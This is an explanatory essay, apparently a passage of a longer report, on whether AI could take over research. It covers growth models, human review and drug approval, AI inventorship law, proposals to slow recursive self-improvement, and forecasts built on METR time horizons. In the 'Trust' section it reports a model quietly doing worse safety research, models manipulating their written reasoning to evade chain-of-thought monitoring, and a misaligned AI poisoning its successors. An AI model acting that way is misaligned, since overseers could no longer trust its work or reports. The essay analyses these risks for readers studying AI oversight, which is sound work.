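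The blog Bayesian Investor argues that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate too far from machines that could each do only one job. Recent AI can learn many kinds of task, and Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of its effect. The blog forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. According to the formula above, that growth would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year.

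The disagreement is mainly about robots. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on. General-purpose robots would do the physical work, and limits such as energy would replace human labour as the main weak links.

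The blog's main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer computer tasks, and the blog assumes that AI will go on to do physical work too. That is a big assumption, because a robot electrician or carer would face the same difficulties as a robot laboratory technician, and its mistakes could injure people.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent recursive self-improvement because it has no separate category for ideas that improve AI. Coey also objects that the model assumes AI won't change how hard ideas are to find, although AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. A further objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines generally, whereas inventors would have strong reasons to concentrate on bottlenecks.

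Jones's own account of weak links supports the last objection. He says that scarce tasks earn high returns, and gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. However, the better a human task pays, the more a company can earn by automating it. This incentive would probably speed up the automation of the last human tasks, but it can't guarantee success. Companies have had good reason to automate care work for decades, and it still depends mostly on people.

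Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model, whose numbers grow as companies invest in AI. They would relieve a shortage of programmers or analysts, but without robots they would not relieve a shortage of electricians. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario partly addresses the criticism that they only extrapolate the past, because it assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Even then, an explosion takes about 40 years in the March paper. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Progress was slow because the cars had to handle rare situations on real roads as well as perform the main task well.

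But Jones and Tonetti go too far when they describe their two cases as extremes. Engineers in the computer industry had to automate one task after another, and even there machines took over only about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. An AI that could learn most jobs, with robots to do the physical parts, might automate tasks much faster. Nobody has built such a system. Their fast scenario is a reasonable guide to a very strong version of past automation, but not an upper limit on what AI could do.

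Economists could test the two views by tracking the share of income that goes to computing. If weak links still dominate, that share should stay small even as AI becomes far more powerful, as it did while ordinary computers improved. If AI is taking over new tasks faster than its existing work gets cheaper, the share should rise year after year, probably well before overall growth reaches 10%. A brief rise would be weak evidence, since the share also rose during the dot-com boom and then fell.

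## Human roles that could remain: choosing aims, checking results and taking responsibility

People could keep some research tasks because AI can't do them, and others because they refuse to let AI do them. Better AI removes the need for people only in the first case. If the law requires an official to approve each new drug, an official must do so until legislators change the law, even if an AI can judge drugs perfectly. Choosing aims, checking results and taking responsibility seem the most likely tasks to stay with people, though not all for the same reason.

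### Choosing aims

Facts alone can't settle which problem matters most. Suppose a committee can fund only one of three projects: a malaria vaccine, a treatment for chronic pain, or a telescope. It can use research to estimate what each would cost and achieve, but whether saving one child is worth more than relieving a thousand adults' pain depends on what people value. Some philosophers think such questions have true answers that a clever enough machine might find, but people would still have to decide whether to act on them.

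The obvious reply is that an AI could find out what people want. It could study what they buy, how they vote and what they say, and might predict a person's considered opinion better than the person could. It could then set a research agenda to match. This is fairly convincing for one person with settled wishes, but less so for a group. Suppose the committee's three members rank the projects like this:

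| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Vaccine | Pain treatment | Telescope |
| Member B | Pain treatment | Telescope | Vaccine |
| Member C | Telescope | Vaccine | Pain treatment |

Two of the three committee members prefer the vaccine to the pain treatment, two prefer the pain treatment to the telescope, and two prefer the telescope to the vaccine. Whichever project the committee funds, a majority would have preferred another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. An AI that knew every member's wishes perfectly would still need a rule for picking a project, and choosing that rule is another decision about values. A persuasive AI could also change the wishes it was meant to follow.

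None of this requires people to choose the details. Anthropic says a newcomer on its staff might be asked to fix a broken export button, a more experienced engineer might have to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. AI has been progressing through the same stages. Once somebody has decided to cure a disease, the choice of which protein to study depends mostly on what will work, and an AI with good research taste could make it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

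People could therefore keep control of the aims while spending very little time on them. A government could take an afternoon to choose the goals for a decade of research. That would be an important power, but it would hardly count against the claim that AI does most research.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a reason for keeping this power that does not depend on what AI can do. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes him as writing that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". This objection would hold even if an AI inferred human wishes perfectly, because people may want to make the choice themselves as well as get the result they would have chosen.

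### Review as the slow step

Checking is different, because most of it concerns facts, and an AI could in principle do it better than people. People are still needed because nobody can yet rely on AI to catch its own mistakes. But people can't read any faster than before, and Anthropic reports an eightfold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer merges. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would need the whole working day to review eight times as much.

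Anthropic treats its shortage of human reviewers as an example of Amdahl's law, the computing version of the weak-link argument. It expects that once Claude's code is as good as human code, engineers will stop writing code and only review it, which would make review the bottleneck.

Anthropic's main remedy is to have Claude review code too. The company estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That is impressive in that these bugs were probably harder to spot than average, having already got past engineers whom Anthropic considers among the best in the world. But Claude would still have missed the other two thirds. If new code had as many such bugs per line as before, eight times as much code would lead to more than five times as many incidents, even with Claude's reviews.

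The estimate may also be too optimistic for code that Claude writes, because human engineers wrote the code in the test. A reviewer from the same family of models may share the misunderstanding that caused a mistake. Two reviewers who each miss two thirds of the bugs will together miss only 44% if they miss bugs independently, but two copies of one model may miss mostly the same ones. The estimate also leaves out the reviewer's false alarms, which take up people's time.

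People don't have to check every result, however. If 1% of an AI's results are unsound, an inspector who examines 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad result. This is true whether the AI produced ten thousand results or ten million, so human checking doesn't have to grow as fast as AI output. But random checks are likely to miss rare faults. If one result in a million is dangerous, 300 checks have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding it. The inspector also has to recognise a bad result, which is difficult when the work is beyond the inspector's ability.

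In mathematics, software can check a proof, so people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Few other fields have such a reliable way to check results.

### Trust and Good's condition

Rare faults matter most in AI R&D because a faulty AI may help build the next one. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successors.

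If people can check a machine's advice on how to control it, they do not have to rely on Good's condition that it is docile. Otherwise they have to trust the advice, even though a machine that was not docile might give advice that looked just as sound.

Developers already have reason to check AI research carefully. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. One of the main ways to catch such behaviour is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this method is becoming less useful, according to Kahn. Newer models can manipulate their written reasoning, and can sometimes do complicated tasks without writing any.

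Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress. Checking would then hold back AI R&D even if AI did all the other steps well. But this would happen only if companies refused to go ahead without good monitoring, and a company losing to a rival may be tempted to go ahead anyway.

### Whether people could follow science they no longer do

Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table* (2000) takes the form of an article in a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years earlier. "Metahumans", far more intelligent than ordinary people, now do the science. They share their findings through a digital link to the brain, and journals print second-hand accounts in human language. Some human scientists have left the field. The rest interpret metahuman work, though even the most brilliant find the journals' accounts puzzling.

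Parts of the story are already recognisable, although it is not evidence about AI. Mathematicians are now writing explanations of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is far too long for anyone to read. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a similar possibility for AI research, using the analogy of a car that teaches itself to fly. The people at the wheel can explain to the public what the car did, but they did not do it themselves.

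In Chiang's story, metahumans have little interest in explaining themselves to people, but developers can train AI to explain its results and answer questions for as long as anyone wants. A good explanation can help people understand things well beyond what they could have discovered themselves. Students learn calculus in months, although very few could have invented it. But some results may have no short explanation. Fifty years after the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians still have no proof that a person could check by hand.

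People can also follow an explanation more easily if they have done similar work. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less AI R&D, they could lose both the expertise and the opportunity to find and fix problems. Anthropic's career ladder suggests how the expertise might be lost. If AI does all the tasks that newcomers once learned from, it is hard to see how anyone would acquire a senior researcher's judgement. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

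People can use a discovery without understanding it. Doctors recommended aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it did. Understanding matters much more when people can't test something safely before using it. A drug company can try a new molecule on 50 volunteers and stop if they fall ill. But if an AI might escape human control, nobody can release it in just one small part of the world and withdraw it if things go wrong.

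### Inventions that no person conceived

AI could be an excellent inventor and still not legally count as one. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. The application has to name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the inventor when he applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light.

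Thaler lost in both the US and the UK. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", meaning a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). It also rejected Thaler's argument that owning the machine gave him a right to the patents. Neither court had to decide whether DABUS had invented anything, so the rulings aren't evidence that AI can't invent. Both courts were interpreting existing statutes, which legislators could change.

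Most inventions that involve AI also involve people, so the harder question is how much a person must contribute. Under the US patent office's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (USPTO, 2025), the same standard applies whether or not the inventor used AI. The office's 2024 guidance had borrowed a test courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. The Federal Register notice (2025) withdraws that approach because the test makes no sense when only one contributor is a person.

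Under US patent law, a person must still have conceived an invention to count as its inventor. According to Mondaq's *USPTO issues revised inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions*, an inventor must have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. So if no person conceived an invention, nobody can patent it in the US, however useful it is.

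A company with such an invention could publish it and let rivals copy it, or keep it secret. Secrecy can work for a manufacturing process but is much harder to maintain for a product that chemists can buy and analyse. If many drugs could not be patented, companies would have less reason to pay for clinical trials, although regulators also give new drugs some protection that does not depend on patents.

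A company will nearly always look for a person to name as the inventor, and lawyers disagree about how much that person must have done. Mondaq's *USPTO publishes new inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions* advises applicants to make sure at least one person conceived every element of the invention they claim. But Mondaq's *USPTO issues superseding guidance on inventorship for AI assisted inventions* suggests that it may now be enough to write an insightful prompt, or to recognise a valuable result and pursue it.

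The two readings could give opposite answers about the experiments in which GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make proteins. People set the goal, and GPT-5 designed the mixtures. It is doubtful that anybody conceived the best mixture on the strict reading, but a scientist who saw its value might qualify as its inventor on the generous one. Courts will have to decide, because the patent office's guidance does not change court precedents.

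If the generous reading prevails, patents will continue to carry human names even if AI does nearly all the inventing. The names would show who was legally entitled to the patent, but would be very poor evidence of who had the idea.

### Approving drugs and other products

An official who decides whether to approve a drug has to judge whether the evidence is sound and what the drug will do to patients. AI may learn to do both. The official also has to decide whether the benefits justify the harm, which is a choice about values. Suppose a drug prevents 50 deaths among 10,000 patients but causes five others. Approving it would mean 45 fewer deaths, but the five people it kills might otherwise have lived, and a regulator may consider causing a death worse than failing to prevent one.

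People also want somebody to answer for the decision. A government can dismiss an official, and injured patients can sue a company, but dismissing or fining an AI would achieve little. Even if AI did all the calculations for a bridge or an aircraft, the public could still insist that a human engineer certify the design and risk their career by doing so.

However, a signature does not guarantee that anyone has judged the work. An official who must approve a hundred AI-written assessments a day cannot examine them properly. The official would still be legally responsible, but patients would be relying on the AI.

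Some of the delay before a product reaches people comes from rules, and some comes from the time physical processes take. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence doesn't, for example, let anyone learn the effects of taking a drug for decades without waiting decades, or hold an election sooner than the constitution allows. People could amend a constitution to allow earlier elections, but no change in the rules would make 20 years of side effects appear in one year. They could still decide to approve the drug without waiting.

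### Proposals to limit self-improving AI

People could also keep a role in research by slowing AI development. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

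Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. This would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. With a 90-day wait, the feedback loop could run at most about four times a year. The rule would not limit how much AI improved each time, and older models could still do research during the wait.

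Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate what different limits would achieve:

| Limit | Delay before AI R&D is fully automated | Delay before nearly all white-collar work is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
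| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Anthropic has separately delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

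Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude came between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous AI, the waits would total only 84 days.

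OpenAI proposes limiting how capable AI becomes rather than how soon a company can use it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They want to limit how far AI can exceed people and raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the AI.

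The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who suggested the measure, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

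Amodei's plan relies on law, while OpenAI's relies on agreement between companies. Voluntary agreements have a fairly weak record so far. In September, six technology executives signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Tribune notes that the leading companies have kept releasing advanced models since their leaders called for a slower pace. However, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, even though this weakened its competitive position.

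### The case against limits

The main objection to stopping is that rivals would carry on. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and the arms-control treaties that governments have been able to verify took decades to prepare.

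In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build it than surrender human control. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI could refuse to build superintelligence even if it couldn't stop others from doing so. But its refusal alone would not keep people in control.

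Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US could not gain enough time by slowing down alone. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long safety research will take and whether anyone can verify an agreement, and neither Amodei nor Lifland can be confident about these questions.

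Limits can also do harm. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare ways of slowing automated AI R&D, warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favoured. Delay also makes patients wait longer for any treatments AI would have found. Pachocki argues that people need much smarter AI soon to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Kahn finds this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is less circular if attackers will get such systems whatever the leading companies do, but then it depends on the same guess about rivals.

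### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI research on cryptography. Work would continue only in small teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. A British official confirmed a new and valid discovery but said it posed no immediate danger.

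In a joint statement in December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

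The discoveries give this argument some support, because if two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could too. But OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in the conclusion, since a pause would restrict their work. Even a year of secrecy can also be valuable if defenders use the time well. Both companies now plan to move their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

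A temporary limit on this research could reasonably end once most important systems had switched to encryption without these weaknesses. Setting an end date for a limit on recursive self-improvement is much harder, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control the resulting AI.

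## When AI might do most research: how the forecasts are made

The time that a limit on AI research could gain depends partly on how soon AI would otherwise do most of that research. Forecasters have tried to estimate when that might happen by extending the trend in AI's abilities, modelling how AI development might unfold, looking at companies' targets, and asking researchers. Nearly all the dates they give are for AI R&D rather than for science as a whole.

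### Extending the trend in time horizons

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It hires contractors to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve reaches 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

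Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. Its 80% horizon was four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the first figure is exactly 16, the curve through both points is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length in hours ÷ 16)

The model would then complete a one-hour task 94% of the time and a 40-hour task 29% of the time.

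METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists some common misreadings of these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and is not 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

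METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at four. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI will complete AI R&D projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

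Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, which is six doublings from 16 hours or eight from four hours. The doublings in the table start in April 2026.

| Doubling time | Six-month tasks at 50% success | Six-month tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 7 months | October 2029 | December 2030 |

Mid-2028 is a reasonable extrapolation of the recent trend, but the trend may not last. Companies have been giving reinforcement learning a growing share of their computing power, which may explain part of the faster pace, but that share can't grow forever.

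### Whether the test can still measure the best models

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its progress report (METR, 2026). METR revised the test in January, but the new version still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, so the measurements have become very imprecise (METR, 2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

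In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

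These results make it risky to extend the original trend to all of AI R&D. An AI could reach a six-month horizon on coding tasks and still choose research projects badly.

### From test tasks to real research

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. They come with complete instructions, and software scores most of the results. In METR's follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when the scoring covered the overall quality of their work. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans may also be too long, because the contractors don't know the project. According to Naam, an expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time.

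Naam used data from inside AI companies to estimate the size of the gap. The 80% horizon, the length of real task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, was only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague or impossible requests. Going from 16 minutes to 1,000 hours takes 12 doublings. Counting from October 2026, AI would get there in October 2029 if the horizon doubles every three months, or in October 2033 if it doubles every seven. Naam expects even slower progress, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's test implied.

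OpenAI reports more encouraging results on longer tasks. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

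Progress at 80% may be slower because length is only one thing that makes real work hard. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent that lacks essential information can fail even a ten-minute task. Naam is right that test horizons greatly overstate what a researcher can safely delegate, but the 80% figure alone probably understates how fast agents are improving.

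### AI 2027 and other scenario models

A scenario model combines several trends and adds the effect of AI on its own development. One common ingredient is "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying the gains from better hardware, higher investment and better algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to 10, which would mean a thousandfold increase in three years. If investment stopped growing, the product would be only 4.5. Nobody knows exactly how much each increase improves AI's abilities, and Genewein and colleagues warn that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions because the errors grow so quickly.

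The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises its account of 2027, in which AI starts the year doing research tasks under human direction, then carries out open-ended research programmes, and by the end of the year learns to improve itself faster than people can follow.

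The forecast behind the scenario assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before. It predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, and one commenter took this as strong evidence against the forecasting model. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months into 2026. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast seems to have been only months early.

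The AI Futures Project had already released a new model in December 2025 that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April forecast had. According to Naam, the group's most recent updates also project a singularity fairly soon.

Commentators still disagree about whether the timeline in *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow. Naam looks at the tasks agents complete reliably, and calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looks at how fast AI as a whole is improving, and thinks reality is several months ahead of the scenario.

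Zvi's evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as AI had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. If AI explained 60%, for example, its contribution alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast, and extra chips and staff would account for the rest.

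Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Imas and Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Full recursive self-improvement would go far beyond a twofold speed-up, which a company could reach while people still made all the important decisions.

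### Company targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this as a system that can advance deep learning and safety research under human supervision. OpenAI knows more about its unreleased models than outside forecasters do, and it can direct money and staff towards the goal. But the date is a target rather than a neutral estimate, and ambitious targets help a company attract investors and employees. OpenAI says it will slow down if it cannot make its systems safe enough.

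The earlier target for a "research intern" shows how hard it can be to judge whether such goals have been met. OpenAI announced the target in autumn 2025 and declared in September 2026 that it had met it, but its definition does not specify how many tasks the system must complete or how often people may step in. A month later, agents working alone were still failing at about two thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI can still say it met the target because the definition allows human direction, and eWeek describes the result as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers".

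The same could happen in 2028. If agents carried out long projects while people chose the questions and judged the answers, OpenAI could fairly claim to have an automated researcher. That would support the claim that AI does most of OpenAI's research, but not all of it. OpenAI could make the target much more informative by publishing a list of projects and a required success rate in advance.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also suggested that many fundamental advances in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he draws an analogy with mathematics, where one upgraded model suddenly began to settle long-standing questions. The analogy gives his forecast some support, but confirming a new training method, unlike checking a proof, requires expensive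 experiments. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of its models in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power and only partly to automation.

### Asking researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI R&D. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked open questions, such as how the researchers expected AI to speed up AI R&D and whether they expected an intelligence explosion. They did not collect a date from everyone, so the study has no median forecast.

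Seventeen participants expected AI to master programming first and then gradually become able to do research by itself. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI R&D, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

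The sample is too small and selective to represent the field. Ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and people with strong views may have been more willing to talk. The split between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret, because company researchers see the newest models, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies.

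Larger surveys produce dates, but the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view. The survey was also conducted before today's AI agents existed.

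| What AI would be able to do | Where the date comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI research under human supervision | OpenAI's target | March 2028 |
| Complete AI R&D projects that take several months | Chan and colleagues' extrapolation | Mid-2028 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 50% chance by 2116 |

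Automating all scientific research probably belongs between the second row and the last two. Chan and colleagues expect AI R&D to be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. One doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected biology and chemistry to take longer because laboratory tests are slow. Medical research may therefore take longer to automate, even if a forecast of 2028 for AI R&D is correct.

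### Data and assumptions

Better data could settle some of these disagreements. If OpenAI kept publishing success rates every month, forecasters could see whether the 80% horizon on real tasks is growing more slowly than the horizon on METR's test. If Anthropic released the evidence it redacted, outsiders could judge how much of its faster progress came from AI.

Other disagreements come from assumptions that today's data can't test. Chan and colleagues' extrapolation requires the recent doubling time to hold for almost two more years. *AI 2027* assumed that doublings would keep getting shorter, which depends on whether AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forecasters also have to decide whether skill at checkable tasks will lead to good judgement, and different answers can put their forecasts a decade apart even when they agree on every measurement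 so far.

The methods share much of the same data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also relied on the test. One planned on the assumption that horizons double every four months, so that "you can put it on a calendar". If METR's tasks turn out to be a poor guide to research, the extrapolations, the scenarios and some of the expert opinions will all be wrong for the same reason.

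### How earlier forecasts turned out

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody came close. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists also came much too early. Both forecasts required AI to take over everything a person does in a job, including the parts nobody had learned to measure.

Several recent forecasts of narrower abilities have been too low. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than 15 hours. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. By spring Claude Mythos Preview had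 reached at least 16 hours. In the same year, according to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that this was too low.

Researchers have also revised their forecasts. In 2022, those surveyed by AI Impacts gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the survey a year later, the date was 2047, 13 years sooner.

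Forecasters seem to underestimate how fast AI improves at tasks that can be scored, and to overestimate how soon those improvements will let it replace a whole profession. In AI R&D, a date around 2028 is fairly believable for writing the code and running the experiments, much of which agents already do. That date is much less certain for deciding what to study and which results to trust, because the models were still weak at this in METR's newest tests.
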